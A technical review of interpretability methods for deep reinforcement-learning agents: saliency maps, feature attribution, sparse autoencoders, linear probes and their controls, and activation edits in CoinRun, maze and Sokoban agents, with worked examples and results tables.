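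The first claim was that an agent playing Breakout had learned to aim at the tunnel that a player can knock through the wall of bricks, which lets the ball bounce around behind it. The evidence was that the saliency map was bright at the tunnel. The researchers then shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel was less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern, so the brightness depended on the tunnel's position on the screen. This discredits the map as evidence of aiming, but it does not show that the agent never aims, because the researchers did not measure whether it still aimed at the moved tunnel.

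In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, perhaps because the agent used it to track its position on its route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each change altered the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early, so the score did affect play, as the saliency map had indicated. But the score stayed about as salient as before, however much the reward fell. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in salience ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

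The last claim was that enemies in Amidar became more salient as they approached the player, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. One enemy showed a weak but statistically clear correlation in the expected direction ($r = -0.28$), but this disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies ($r = -0.03$).

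### What the Pong map hides

Blüml and colleagues describe a failure that is harder to notice. PPO agents trained on Pong position their paddle according to where the opponent's paddle is, as their behaviour in the altered game showed. The saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would conclude that the agents use all the relevant objects.

The map need not have been wrong. It shows where the output is sensitive, but not what the network computes from those places. A simplified agent makes the difference clear. Suppose its preference for moving up is

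$$\ell = \alpha b + \beta e + \kappa p$$

where $b$, $e$ and $p$ are the heights of the ball, the opponent's paddle and the agent's own paddle. If blurring an object shifts the network's estimate of its height by $\delta$, the three objects have saliencies proportional to $\alpha^2\delta^2$, $\beta^2\delta^2$ and $\kappa^2\delta^2$. An agent that follows the ball has $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\kappa = -1$. An agent with $\kappa = +1$ has the same map, although it responds to the sum of the two heights instead of their difference and could not play. Squaring removes the signs, and with them the relation between the objects.

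In training, $b$ and $e$ are almost equal, so any agent with $\alpha + \beta = 1$ and $\kappa = -1$ plays about equally well. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the ball is nearly half as bright on the map as the opponent's paddle. But when the opponent freezes, this agent moves only 40% of the way from the opponent's height to the ball's, so it misses the ball even though all three objects are salient.

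A map may also misrepresent where the output is sensitive. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reviews the evidence from image classifiers and concludes that visual inspection cannot establish whether a map is accurate in this respect. In one line of work, some saliency methods were insensitive to the network's parameters or to its training labels. In another, researchers removed the most salient features and retrained the network, and several methods did little better than a random ranking.

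### Saliency as a source of predictions

Despite these problems, saliency maps are still useful if researchers treat them as a source of hypotheses. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency within each object, averaged it over 50 screens, and then tested hypotheses based on these averages. Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs so that the total stays the same.

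In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN or a close relative, but only about 20% in agents trained with PPO and A2C. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN-type agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents, so unfamiliar pixels alone do not explain the failures. The experiment confirms that the DQN-type agents depended on how the bricks looked, but it does not show what they used the bricks for.

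In a version of Pong with two balls, agents in a later test mostly went for the ball that had been more salient in their saliency maps, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. The second ball kept some saliency in the maps of agents that had earned no reward from it, and these agents still sometimes played it.

A third experiment is less conclusive. A simulated arm learned to press coloured buttons in fixed positions, and the buttons had little saliency, which suggested that the agent had memorised the movements. The buttons had more saliency for agents trained with buttons that moved, but those agents scored far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the agents trained with fixed buttons. Beylier and colleagues compared two separately trained groups. To show that the first group had memorised the positions, they would have had to test that group with the buttons moved.

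### Features in a CoinRun agent

Saliency maps cover only the input, but the same idea can be applied to a layer inside the network. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a CoinRun agent trained with PPO for about two billion steps. They first tried *feature visualisation*, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen unit responds strongly. This can produce recognisable patterns in image classifiers, but beyond the first layer of the CoinRun network it produced only clouds of colour. The researchers suspect that the network recognises objects from small configurations of pixels, a method that works on the game's own screens but gives unpredictable results on other images.

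They therefore collected the real game frames in which each feature was most active. To find the features that mattered, they used *attribution*, which divides an output among the activations that contributed to it. If $a$ is the vector of activations in a hidden layer and $F$ computes the value estimate from it, the attribution is

$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(u a)\, du$$

The integral averages the sensitivity of $F$ to each activation as all of them grow from zero to their actual levels. The components add up to $F(a) - F(0)$, the whole difference from the zero baseline. A further step grouped activations that contributed together. In the third convolutional layer, this produced features that responded to coins, buzzsaws (stationary obstacles) and enemies moving left, among other things.

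The agent failed in about one level in 200, and with these features Hilton and colleagues could usually explain why. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, jumped into the saw. In another, the value estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for one step because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw. The researchers picked these examples by hand and explained them after the event.

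The edits to the network were a stricter test. If a direction $v$ in the layer's activations detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its other skills alone. The researchers changed the next layer's weights so that they first multiply the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

which removes the part of the activations along $v$. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

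| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first edit had a large and specific effect, so the agent uses this feature to avoid buzzsaws. The last row shows that it also uses other features. Making the buzzsaws invisible increased failures by about 32 percentage points, while the edit increased them by about 12, or 39% as much. The researchers could not raise this share above roughly 50% without damaging other skills. The second edit was a little less specific, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

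The researchers did not run this test on the coin feature, whose attribution is harder to interpret. A coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. *Understanding RL Vision* points out that if a network's value estimate should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% each for the coin and the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The two versions would behave almost identically in ordinary levels but have different attributions. A feature that responds to coins and raises the value estimate is therefore poor evidence that the agent is heading for the coin. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, the value estimate did not determine where the agent went.

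### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only in agents trained on many levels, and only for the kinds of thing that varied between levels. The level generator varies the positions of objects, and the interpretable features detected objects. The generator uses few visual patterns, and the features in earlier layers looked like memorised arrangements of colour. The researchers therefore proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, that a network usually develops interpretable features for whatever varies enough in training, and only for that. They suggest that with little variety a network can do well by memorising, so it does not need general features.

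To test it, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's features were interpretable, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table shows averages over the two agents and, in the last column, over the two researchers as well.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
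|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed over 99% of their training levels, so their training scores did not distinguish them. The overall trend is clear, but the ratings are noisy, ranging from 4% to 53% for 100 training levels. The raters could sometimes guess the number of training levels from how smoothly the value estimate rose, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

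No later study appears to have repeated this experiment with other games or larger networks. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares attribution maps for five kinds of CoinRun agent, but all five trained on ten levels, so it cannot test the effect of variety in the training levels.

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, studied whether networks group game screens by meaning. They criticise earlier plots of DQN's activations, like the one for Space Invaders, because these came from Atari games with fixed scenes, where screens with similar meaning also have similar pixels. They used Procgen games and added a module that sorts the network's activations into clusters during training. Fifteen people watched clips from each cluster in three games and mostly agreed with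 statements that the clusters were interpretable. This is limited evidence about ordinary agents, because the module itself encourages tighter clusters. A plot of activations from a standard PPO agent showed no clear clusters.

### Sparse autoencoders

Much recent work looks for features with *sparse autoencoders*. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that they are used because a network represents far more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes several. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Each entry is a feature and ideally corresponds to one quantity.

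In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie applied sparse autoencoders to 24 DQN agents that played Ms. Pac-Man. Each autoencoder had 2,048 possible features for a layer of 512 units and used at most 50 at a time. Between 70% and 85% of the features never became active in 2,500 games. For 17 of the 24 agents, fewer than 512 features were active, so there was little sign that these small networks represented more quantities than the layer had units.

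DuPlessie judged by inspection that most of the moderately sparse features were interpretable, and showed the effect of removing two of them. One was most active when the player left the bottom right corner after picking up a power-up there. Removing it raised the estimated values of moving down or right, so it normally steers the agent away from an area it has already cleared. The other responded to two unrelated situations, and removing it also changed the network's action values. The paper does not report how either removal affected whole games.

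Autoencoders don't always improve on simpler methods. In an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that single channels of the network already contained every interpretable feature the autoencoders produced. For features that track the agent's actions, the autoencoders' F1 scores, which measure detection accuracy, were on average 5.9% lower than those of single channels. Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun features were also close to single channels.

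Many of these results depend on matching features to human concepts. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, scores the features of an agent in a rule-learning game against concepts such as the shape the agent selected. Such a match is a correlation, so the agent may not use the feature.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) goes further by setting selected features to zero while a robot performs a task. It compares the drop in success with the drop from zeroing randomly chosen active features, because removing any active feature might harm the policy. The robot policies it studies are of a type that usually learns from demonstrations rather than reward. The results varied between policies. In one, called π0.5, the damage was not concentrated in the top-ranked features, so a high rank was a poor guide to which features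 the policy depended on most.

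## Decoding task information from an agent's activations

With a linear probe, the researcher chooses a variable that matters to the task, such as the coin's position, and tests whether a linear function can compute it from the agent's activations. A sparse autoencoder instead produces features that the researcher then has to interpret.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

1. Choose a variable whose true value the environment can supply, such as the coin's square.
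2. Run the trained agent with its weights fixed. At each step, record the activations $h$ of one layer and the true value $y$.
3. Fit the probe on recordings from one set of episodes. A linear probe has the form
$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$
where $W$ and $b$ are the numbers to fit. If $y$ is a quantity, $g$ leaves the result unchanged. If $y$ is a category, $g$ turns the result into probabilities.
4. Score the probe's predictions on episodes that played no part in the fitting.

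Suppose a layer of the corridor agent has two units and the coin lies on a different square in each episode. We fit the probe to the first three recordings below and test it on the last two.

| Recording | Agent's square | Coin's square | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 6 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| Fitting | 6 | 9 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 9.0 |
| Fitting | 7 | 4 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 4.0 |
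| Test | 5 | 10 | 1.48 | 0.50 | 9.8 |
| Test | 8 | 3 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 3.3 |

The fitted probe is $\hat{y} = 10h_1 - 10h_2$. Its perfect predictions on the first three recordings are not evidence that it works, because two weights and a constant can fit almost any three recordings. On the two new recordings it is off by 0.2 and 0.3 squares, a root-mean-square error of 0.25. Always guessing 5, the average in the fitting set, gives an error of 3.8. Neither unit gives the coin's position by itself. $h_1$ increases with both the agent's position and the coin's, and subtracting $h_2$ removes the agent's contribution.

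### Controls and the errors they catch

The minimum test of a probe is to compare it with a constant guess, and this matters most when one answer is very common. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies a language-model task in which an assistant should speak at only about 13% of decision points, so a probe that always predicts silence is right about 87% of the time. Many studies report an F1 score instead of accuracy, which is low if a probe misses most cases of a category or raises many false alarms.

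Training a probe on the raw input helps avoid a different error, crediting the network with information that was already easy to read in the picture. If a picture of the corridor has one pixel per square, a linear probe can find the coin by multiplying the amount of coin colour in each pixel by the number of its square and adding the results. If a probe on the activations does no better than this, the network has not made the coin's position any easier to read.

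Even a network with random weights may make some facts easier to decode, because its many units combine parts of the input image in different ways. Researchers therefore fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network. Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks' probe scores is due to training.

The probe may also succeed through its own capacity to learn. To measure this, the researcher sets it a *control task* with meaningless labels, such as one random number for each level. A probe that predicts these numbers on further recordings from the same levels has simply memorised the levels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the resulting measure:

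$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real variable} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A simpler check is to shuffle the real labels among the recordings. The probe's score on the shuffled labels is the true chance level for those data. Both checks matter more for complex probes. The same review cites a proof that a flexible enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any computation the researcher proposes.

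The way the researcher splits the recordings can also inflate the score. Successive frames of a game are almost identical, so a random split leaves nearly every test frame with a close copy in the fitting set. Splitting by episode prevents this, but if both sets contain episodes from the same level, the probe can still identify the level and return the coin position that goes with it. Splitting by level is therefore safer.

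Finally, evaluating the probe out of distribution, for example with the coin in places where it never appeared during training, tests whether the representation is robust as well as present.

### Atari agents that play well and decode badly

An early benchmark shows why the untrained network matters. An Atari console keeps the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used commented source code for 22 games to find which bytes hold variables such as the ball's position or the number of lives. They excluded variables that hardly changed, then fitted a linear classifier for each remaining variable on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000, with duplicates between the two sets removed.

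They built the benchmark mainly to compare methods that learn from images without reward, but they also probed PPO agents trained for 50 million frames. The table gives F1 scores for some of the games, measured on frames from the PPO agents' own play. The last column gives the scores of a network of the same design trained directly on the true values, as an approximate upper limit.

| Game | PPO agent's game score | Constant guess | Untrained network | PPO agent | Trained on true values |
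|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 580 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Boxing | 93 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Mean of all 22 games | – | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The probes did worse on the trained agents than on the untrained network in 20 of the 22 games. The trained agent and the untrained network tied in Asteroids, and training helped only in Tennis. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent never earned a reward, training had removed nearly all the information that the random weights preserved.

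The Pong result is the strangest. The agent won by the full 21 points, so its network must have used some information about where things were on the screen. One possible explanation is that the researchers probed the last layer before the outputs, and the agent computes its action from that layer by a linear formula. The layer therefore has to carry only what distinguishes one action from another, such as the difference in height between the ball and the paddle, and may no longer contain either height separately. Strict scoring may also have contributed, because each possible position was a separate category and a prediction one pixel out counted as wrong. Nobody tested these explanations, and Anand and colleagues call their results on PPO agents preliminary.

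Later work used the benchmark mainly for its original purpose, comparing networks that learn from images without reward. *State Representation Learning Using an Unbalanced Atlas* (2023), for example, compared such networks on 19 of the games, so its results don't settle what reward-trained agents represent.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

An agent trained only on reward can develop task information that can be decoded from its activations when the task requires it. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) trained blind agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. Their only inputs were the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, all measured relative to where they started. A recurrent network carried information from step to step. In new houses the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the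 time, mostly by following walls. Agents without memory almost never succeeded.

The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear probe on their memory detected whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy. Ten of the 3,072 memory values were enough for 96% accuracy. The baseline for comparison was random guessing, at 50%, which is too low if collisions are much rarer or much more common than non-collisions.

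To test whether the agent's memory held a map, they trained a larger, nonlinear decoder to draw the floor plan around the agent's route from its final memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the area where predicted and true free space overlapped by the total area covered by either. In houses new to both the agent and the decoder, the average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same routes. The decoder also learned what houses usually look like. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The gap between the two scores is therefore better evidence of a map than the drawings are.

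In a further experiment, a second agent started the same journey with the first agent's final memory. Its paths were 85.0% as efficient as the shortest route, while the first agent's were 62.9%. The gain was 13 percentage points over second agents that started with an empty memory or an untrained network's memory, which is a fairer comparison. The memory was just as useful for the return journey, which suggests that it was more than a list of moves. But the second agent was trained to use this memory, so the experiment shows that a policy can navigate by the information in it, not how far the first agent did so.

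In the same study, blind agents trained in a single house with fixed coordinates learned a narrow solution by memorising the shortest paths. They reached 99% efficiency in training, far better than the agents with maps, but failed completely in new environments.

The evidence that agents with a depth camera form a map was inconclusive. The untrained network had a higher overlap score than the trained one (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained network scored higher on a measure that gives equal weight to free and blocked space (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution, and a camera may provide one.

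### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero's activations for concepts that a program has to work out from the board. Finding the position of a piece would not be informative, because the board already describes the state completely. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. The concepts came from ordinary chess engines and ranged from whether a side has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to the engine's evaluation of the whole position.

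The researchers fitted sparse linear probes, which use only a few of the activations, at every block of AlphaZero's network and at many points in training. The probes could predict many concepts more accurately from the activations than from the input, so the network had computed information relevant to those concepts. Many of the concepts became predictable from the activations at about the same early stage of training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results.

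McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimates from the human concepts. Early in training, the number and type of pieces on each side predicted the estimates best. King safety and mobility became important much later. This links the concepts more closely to AlphaZero's decisions, but McGrath and colleagues say their method doesn't measure causation. Work on Sokoban agents has since gone further by editing the plans that probes had found.

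A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched AlphaZero's activations for new concepts instead of starting from a list of human ones. This avoids one limitation of probes, which can only find concepts that a researcher has thought to label. The paper kept a concept only if another AI agent could learn it. Four leading grandmasters then studied example positions for the concepts.

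### A position code that needed its own objective

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, probed agents in ForageWorld, a survival game on a 96-by-96 grid. Each agent sees only the 9-by-11 area around it. It must find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and every episode takes place in a new arena. The agents were trained with PPO and had a recurrent memory of 512 units. They first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to food patches they had found.

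The researchers fitted a separate probe for each time difference $\Delta t$, to predict where the agent had been or would be that many steps away. They used ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{A,\,b} \; \sum_{i} \left\lVert Y^{i}_{t+\Delta t} - (A h^{i}_t + b) \right\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert^2$$

Here $Y$ holds the two coordinates to predict and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, which the fit needs because some units stay inactive for whole episodes. The researchers fitted each probe on the first 75% of every episode and scored it on the last 25%, so neighbouring time steps could not inflate the result much.

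The probes beat chance as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. In a later account with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the result for future positions a strong indicator of planning and stress that no training objective rewarded planning.

However, these agents were also trained to output their current position relative to their starting point. This output is in effect a probe whose errors also train the network, so it is not surprising that another probe could read the position. Without this objective, decoding fell to chance for both past and future positions, so reward alone had not produced a position code that a linear probe could read.

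The agents without the objective still moved in much the same way. They earned less reward in large arenas but not in small ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to know its position to navigate a large arena. That is plausible, but the agents must have navigated small arenas some other way, perhaps with a nonlinear position code or a memory of directions to food. The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues had an easier task because they received their position as an input.

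The comparison with chance also overstates the evidence for planning. The chance level was based on how far agents move on average, which doesn't account for where an agent is or which way it is going. An agent at the edge of the arena can only move along it or inwards, and one halfway along a straight path will probably continue. A better baseline would be a probe that receives the agent's true position and recent movement. The network's activations would suggest a plan only if they predicted the agent's future position better than that probe did.

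### Which representations transfer to new tasks

A researcher can freeze an agent's representation and test whether it helps a new agent learn something else, without looking for a particular variable. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained DQN agents to reach one goal in a small maze, copied and froze the layers up to the representation, and trained a new value network on top for each of 173 possible goals. With 150 representations, this gave 25,950 combinations of representation and goal. They counted a representation as good if the new agent learned faster than one that started from scratch.

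The researchers measured six properties of each representation:

- *Complexity reduction* is how much the representation simplifies the value function that the agent has to learn.
- *Dynamics awareness* is high if states a few steps apart have more similar activations than distant ones.
- *Diversity* is high if the activations keep different states distinct.
- *Orthogonality* is high if the activations for different states overlap little.
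- *Sparsity* is the share of features that are inactive at a time.
- *Non-interference* is high if learning about one state does not disturb the estimates for others.

The representations that transferred best had high complexity reduction, medium to high dynamics awareness and diversity, and medium orthogonality and sparsity. For several of these properties, a higher value was not always better, so none of them can be used alone to score generality. In a smaller test, an agent transferred between modes of three Atari games. Its representation also had high complexity reduction and medium diversity, but its orthogonality and sparsity were high.

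Representations learned with the standard activation function, ReLU, often helped new agents learn goals close to the training goal, but for distant goals they were much worse than starting from scratch. With an activation function that keeps most features at zero, nearly all representations helped with both near and distant goals. All the goals were in the same maze, though, so the study doesn't show whether either kind of representation would be useful in a new one.

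The form of the new value network also mattered. When the network was linear, no representation beat learning from scratch. A linear probe could therefore miss information that a slightly more flexible network can use.

### Failed probes and narrow codes

A probe may fail because it targeted the wrong variable. In ForageWorld, probes could read the agent's position relative to the starting point but not in coordinates centred on the agent. If the researchers had tested only agent-centred coordinates, they would have reported that the agent had no spatial representation. It makes sense to try other layers, related variables and a modestly nonlinear probe with a control task before concluding that information is absent.

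A probe that works in ordinary situations and fails in unusual ones is more informative. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, probed driving policies, including one trained with PPO, for where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. They subtracted the score of a probe on the raw input from the score of the probe on the activations, partly because the policies received different inputs. The PPO policy covered 99% of the distance to its goals in simulation, and its activations predicted other vehicles' positions better than the raw input did. But in near-collisions, the policies often represented the critical vehicle's movement too late. When the researchers removed other vehicles at random, the policies drove worse, although driving should have been easier. Like the Atari agents in simplified games, they seem to have depended partly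 on features irrelevant to the task.

When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside the network, the policy's decoded plan moved towards a safer path. This is some evidence that the policies use these predictions, but the researchers decoded the plan with another probe, so the result doesn't show that the car would have driven differently.

A researcher can test whether a representation is narrow by fitting one probe on training levels and scoring it on altered levels. The researcher then fits a second probe on some altered levels and scores it on others.

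| First probe, on altered levels | Second probe, on altered levels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The same code works in both settings |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The information is present, but in a different form |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The information is missing, or the probe or variable is wrong |

The middle row is evidence of a narrow code. The agent's later layers learned to read the code that the network produces in training, so they are likely to misread the new form just as the first probe does, even though the information is still in the activations.

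The variable must also change independently of other variables in the recordings used to fit the first probe. Otherwise, the probe may fail on altered levels because the probe, rather than the agent, relies on a shortcut.

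## Editing activations to see what drives behaviour

To test whether an agent uses the information a probe can decode, researchers edit its activations during a run and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

### Three kinds of edit

*Resampling*, also known as activation patching, copies some activations from a run on a different input into the current run. *Adding a vector* shifts the activations $h$ in a chosen direction $v$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the shift. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activations to zero.

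The table compares these edits on the two-unit layer from the probing example, where the probe $10h_1 - 10h_2$ recovered the coin's square. The agent is on square 6 and the coin is on square 9.

| Edit | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Coin's square, by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 0.60 | 9 |
| Copy both units from a run with the agent on 6 and the coin on 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Copy only $h_1$ from a run with the agent on 8 and the coin on 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 4 |
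| Add −0.70 to $h_1$ | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Set $h_1$ to zero | 0 | 0.60 | −6 |

Copying both units from another run gives a state that the network produces on its own. Copying only one unit from a run in which the agent is elsewhere combines two situations, and the probe then decodes a coin position that occurred in neither. Zeroing $h_1$ makes the state represent a coin outside the corridor, so the agent's next move is poor evidence of how it uses the coin's position.

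Ablation is also hard to interpret because networks are often redundant. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, zeroed blocks of units in agents that balanced a pole on a cart or swung up a pendulum. The pole-balancing agent performed just as well with 30% of its first layer zeroed, and some ablations raised the pendulum agent's return. An unchanged score may therefore mean that other units carry the same information, while a large drop may reflect only general damage to the network. An edit that makes the agent do something specific and competent is better evidence than one that makes it fail.

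### A maze network with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited the activations of one of the maze agents from Langosco and colleagues' goal-misgeneralisation experiments. This agent was trained to reach cheese placed somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

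The researchers first checked whether this choice was predictable. They sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression was right 82.4% of the time on held-out mazes, using only three distances:

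- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese

The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An agent that weighed only the length of each route would not use straight-line distance, because walls make it a poor measure of how far the agent has to walk. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it.

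About halfway through the network is a layer of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers picked out, by eye, 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test them, they replaced the activations in these channels with those from a different maze. The agent's most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

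The difference between the 40% and the 11% is more informative than the 40% alone. Combining activations from two mazes could disrupt the network by itself, but it would do so in both conditions, so most of the difference should come from the cheese's location. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little other information. The channels may still matter in the remaining mazes, because two cheese positions often require the same move and the agent often ignores distant cheese.

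A much smaller edit also worked. The researchers set a single activation in one of these channels to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked for each target square, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the $n$ moves on the direct path there:

$$\left(\prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi(a_k \mid s_k)\right)^{1/n}$$

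In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the agent's probability per move of following the path to the target square averaged 0.647 over all squares when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Picking among the five actions at random would score 0.2. Still, at 0.647 per move, an agent would complete a ten-move path without a detour only about 1% of the time. The edit worked worst for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the cheese must also influence the agent through parts of the network that the researchers did not find.

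Mini and colleagues also built a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did nothing. These asymmetries surprised the researchers. One possible reason that adding the cheese vector had no effect is that later layers respond only to whether a spot contains cheese, so doubling the signal would change nothing.

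Both explanations of a high score partly apply to this agent. It represents the cheese's location and acts on it even when the cheese is outside the training region, as an agent that had learned the task would. But it also uses the shortcut of heading for the corner, and often does so instead of going to the cheese when the cheese is far away. An observer who saw only these failures might conclude that the agent had never learned about cheese.

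### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent had learned to plan its pushes. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses those evaluations to choose its actions.

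Their agent is a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of recurrent network with no built-in search and no separate model of how moves change the board. Each of its three layers keeps a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square, and updates it three times per move. Each update uses 3-by-3 convolutions, so information mostly spreads one square at a time. These agents solve more levels when they have to wait before moving, which gives them extra updates, but a network without plans might also benefit from extra computation.

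Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square from the network's memory at that square: whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Across the whole board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate with successive updates, as they should if the network was improving a plan.

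The researchers then used the probes to edit the plan. A probe has a vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, such as "pushed left" or "never". To write that answer into square $(x, y)$, they added the vector to the memory $g$ at that square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. The routes were for the agent in some levels and for a box in others. They wrote "never" into squares on the short route and a direction into one square to start the agent or box on the long route. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length. The table gives success rates on 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five sets of vectors.

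| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

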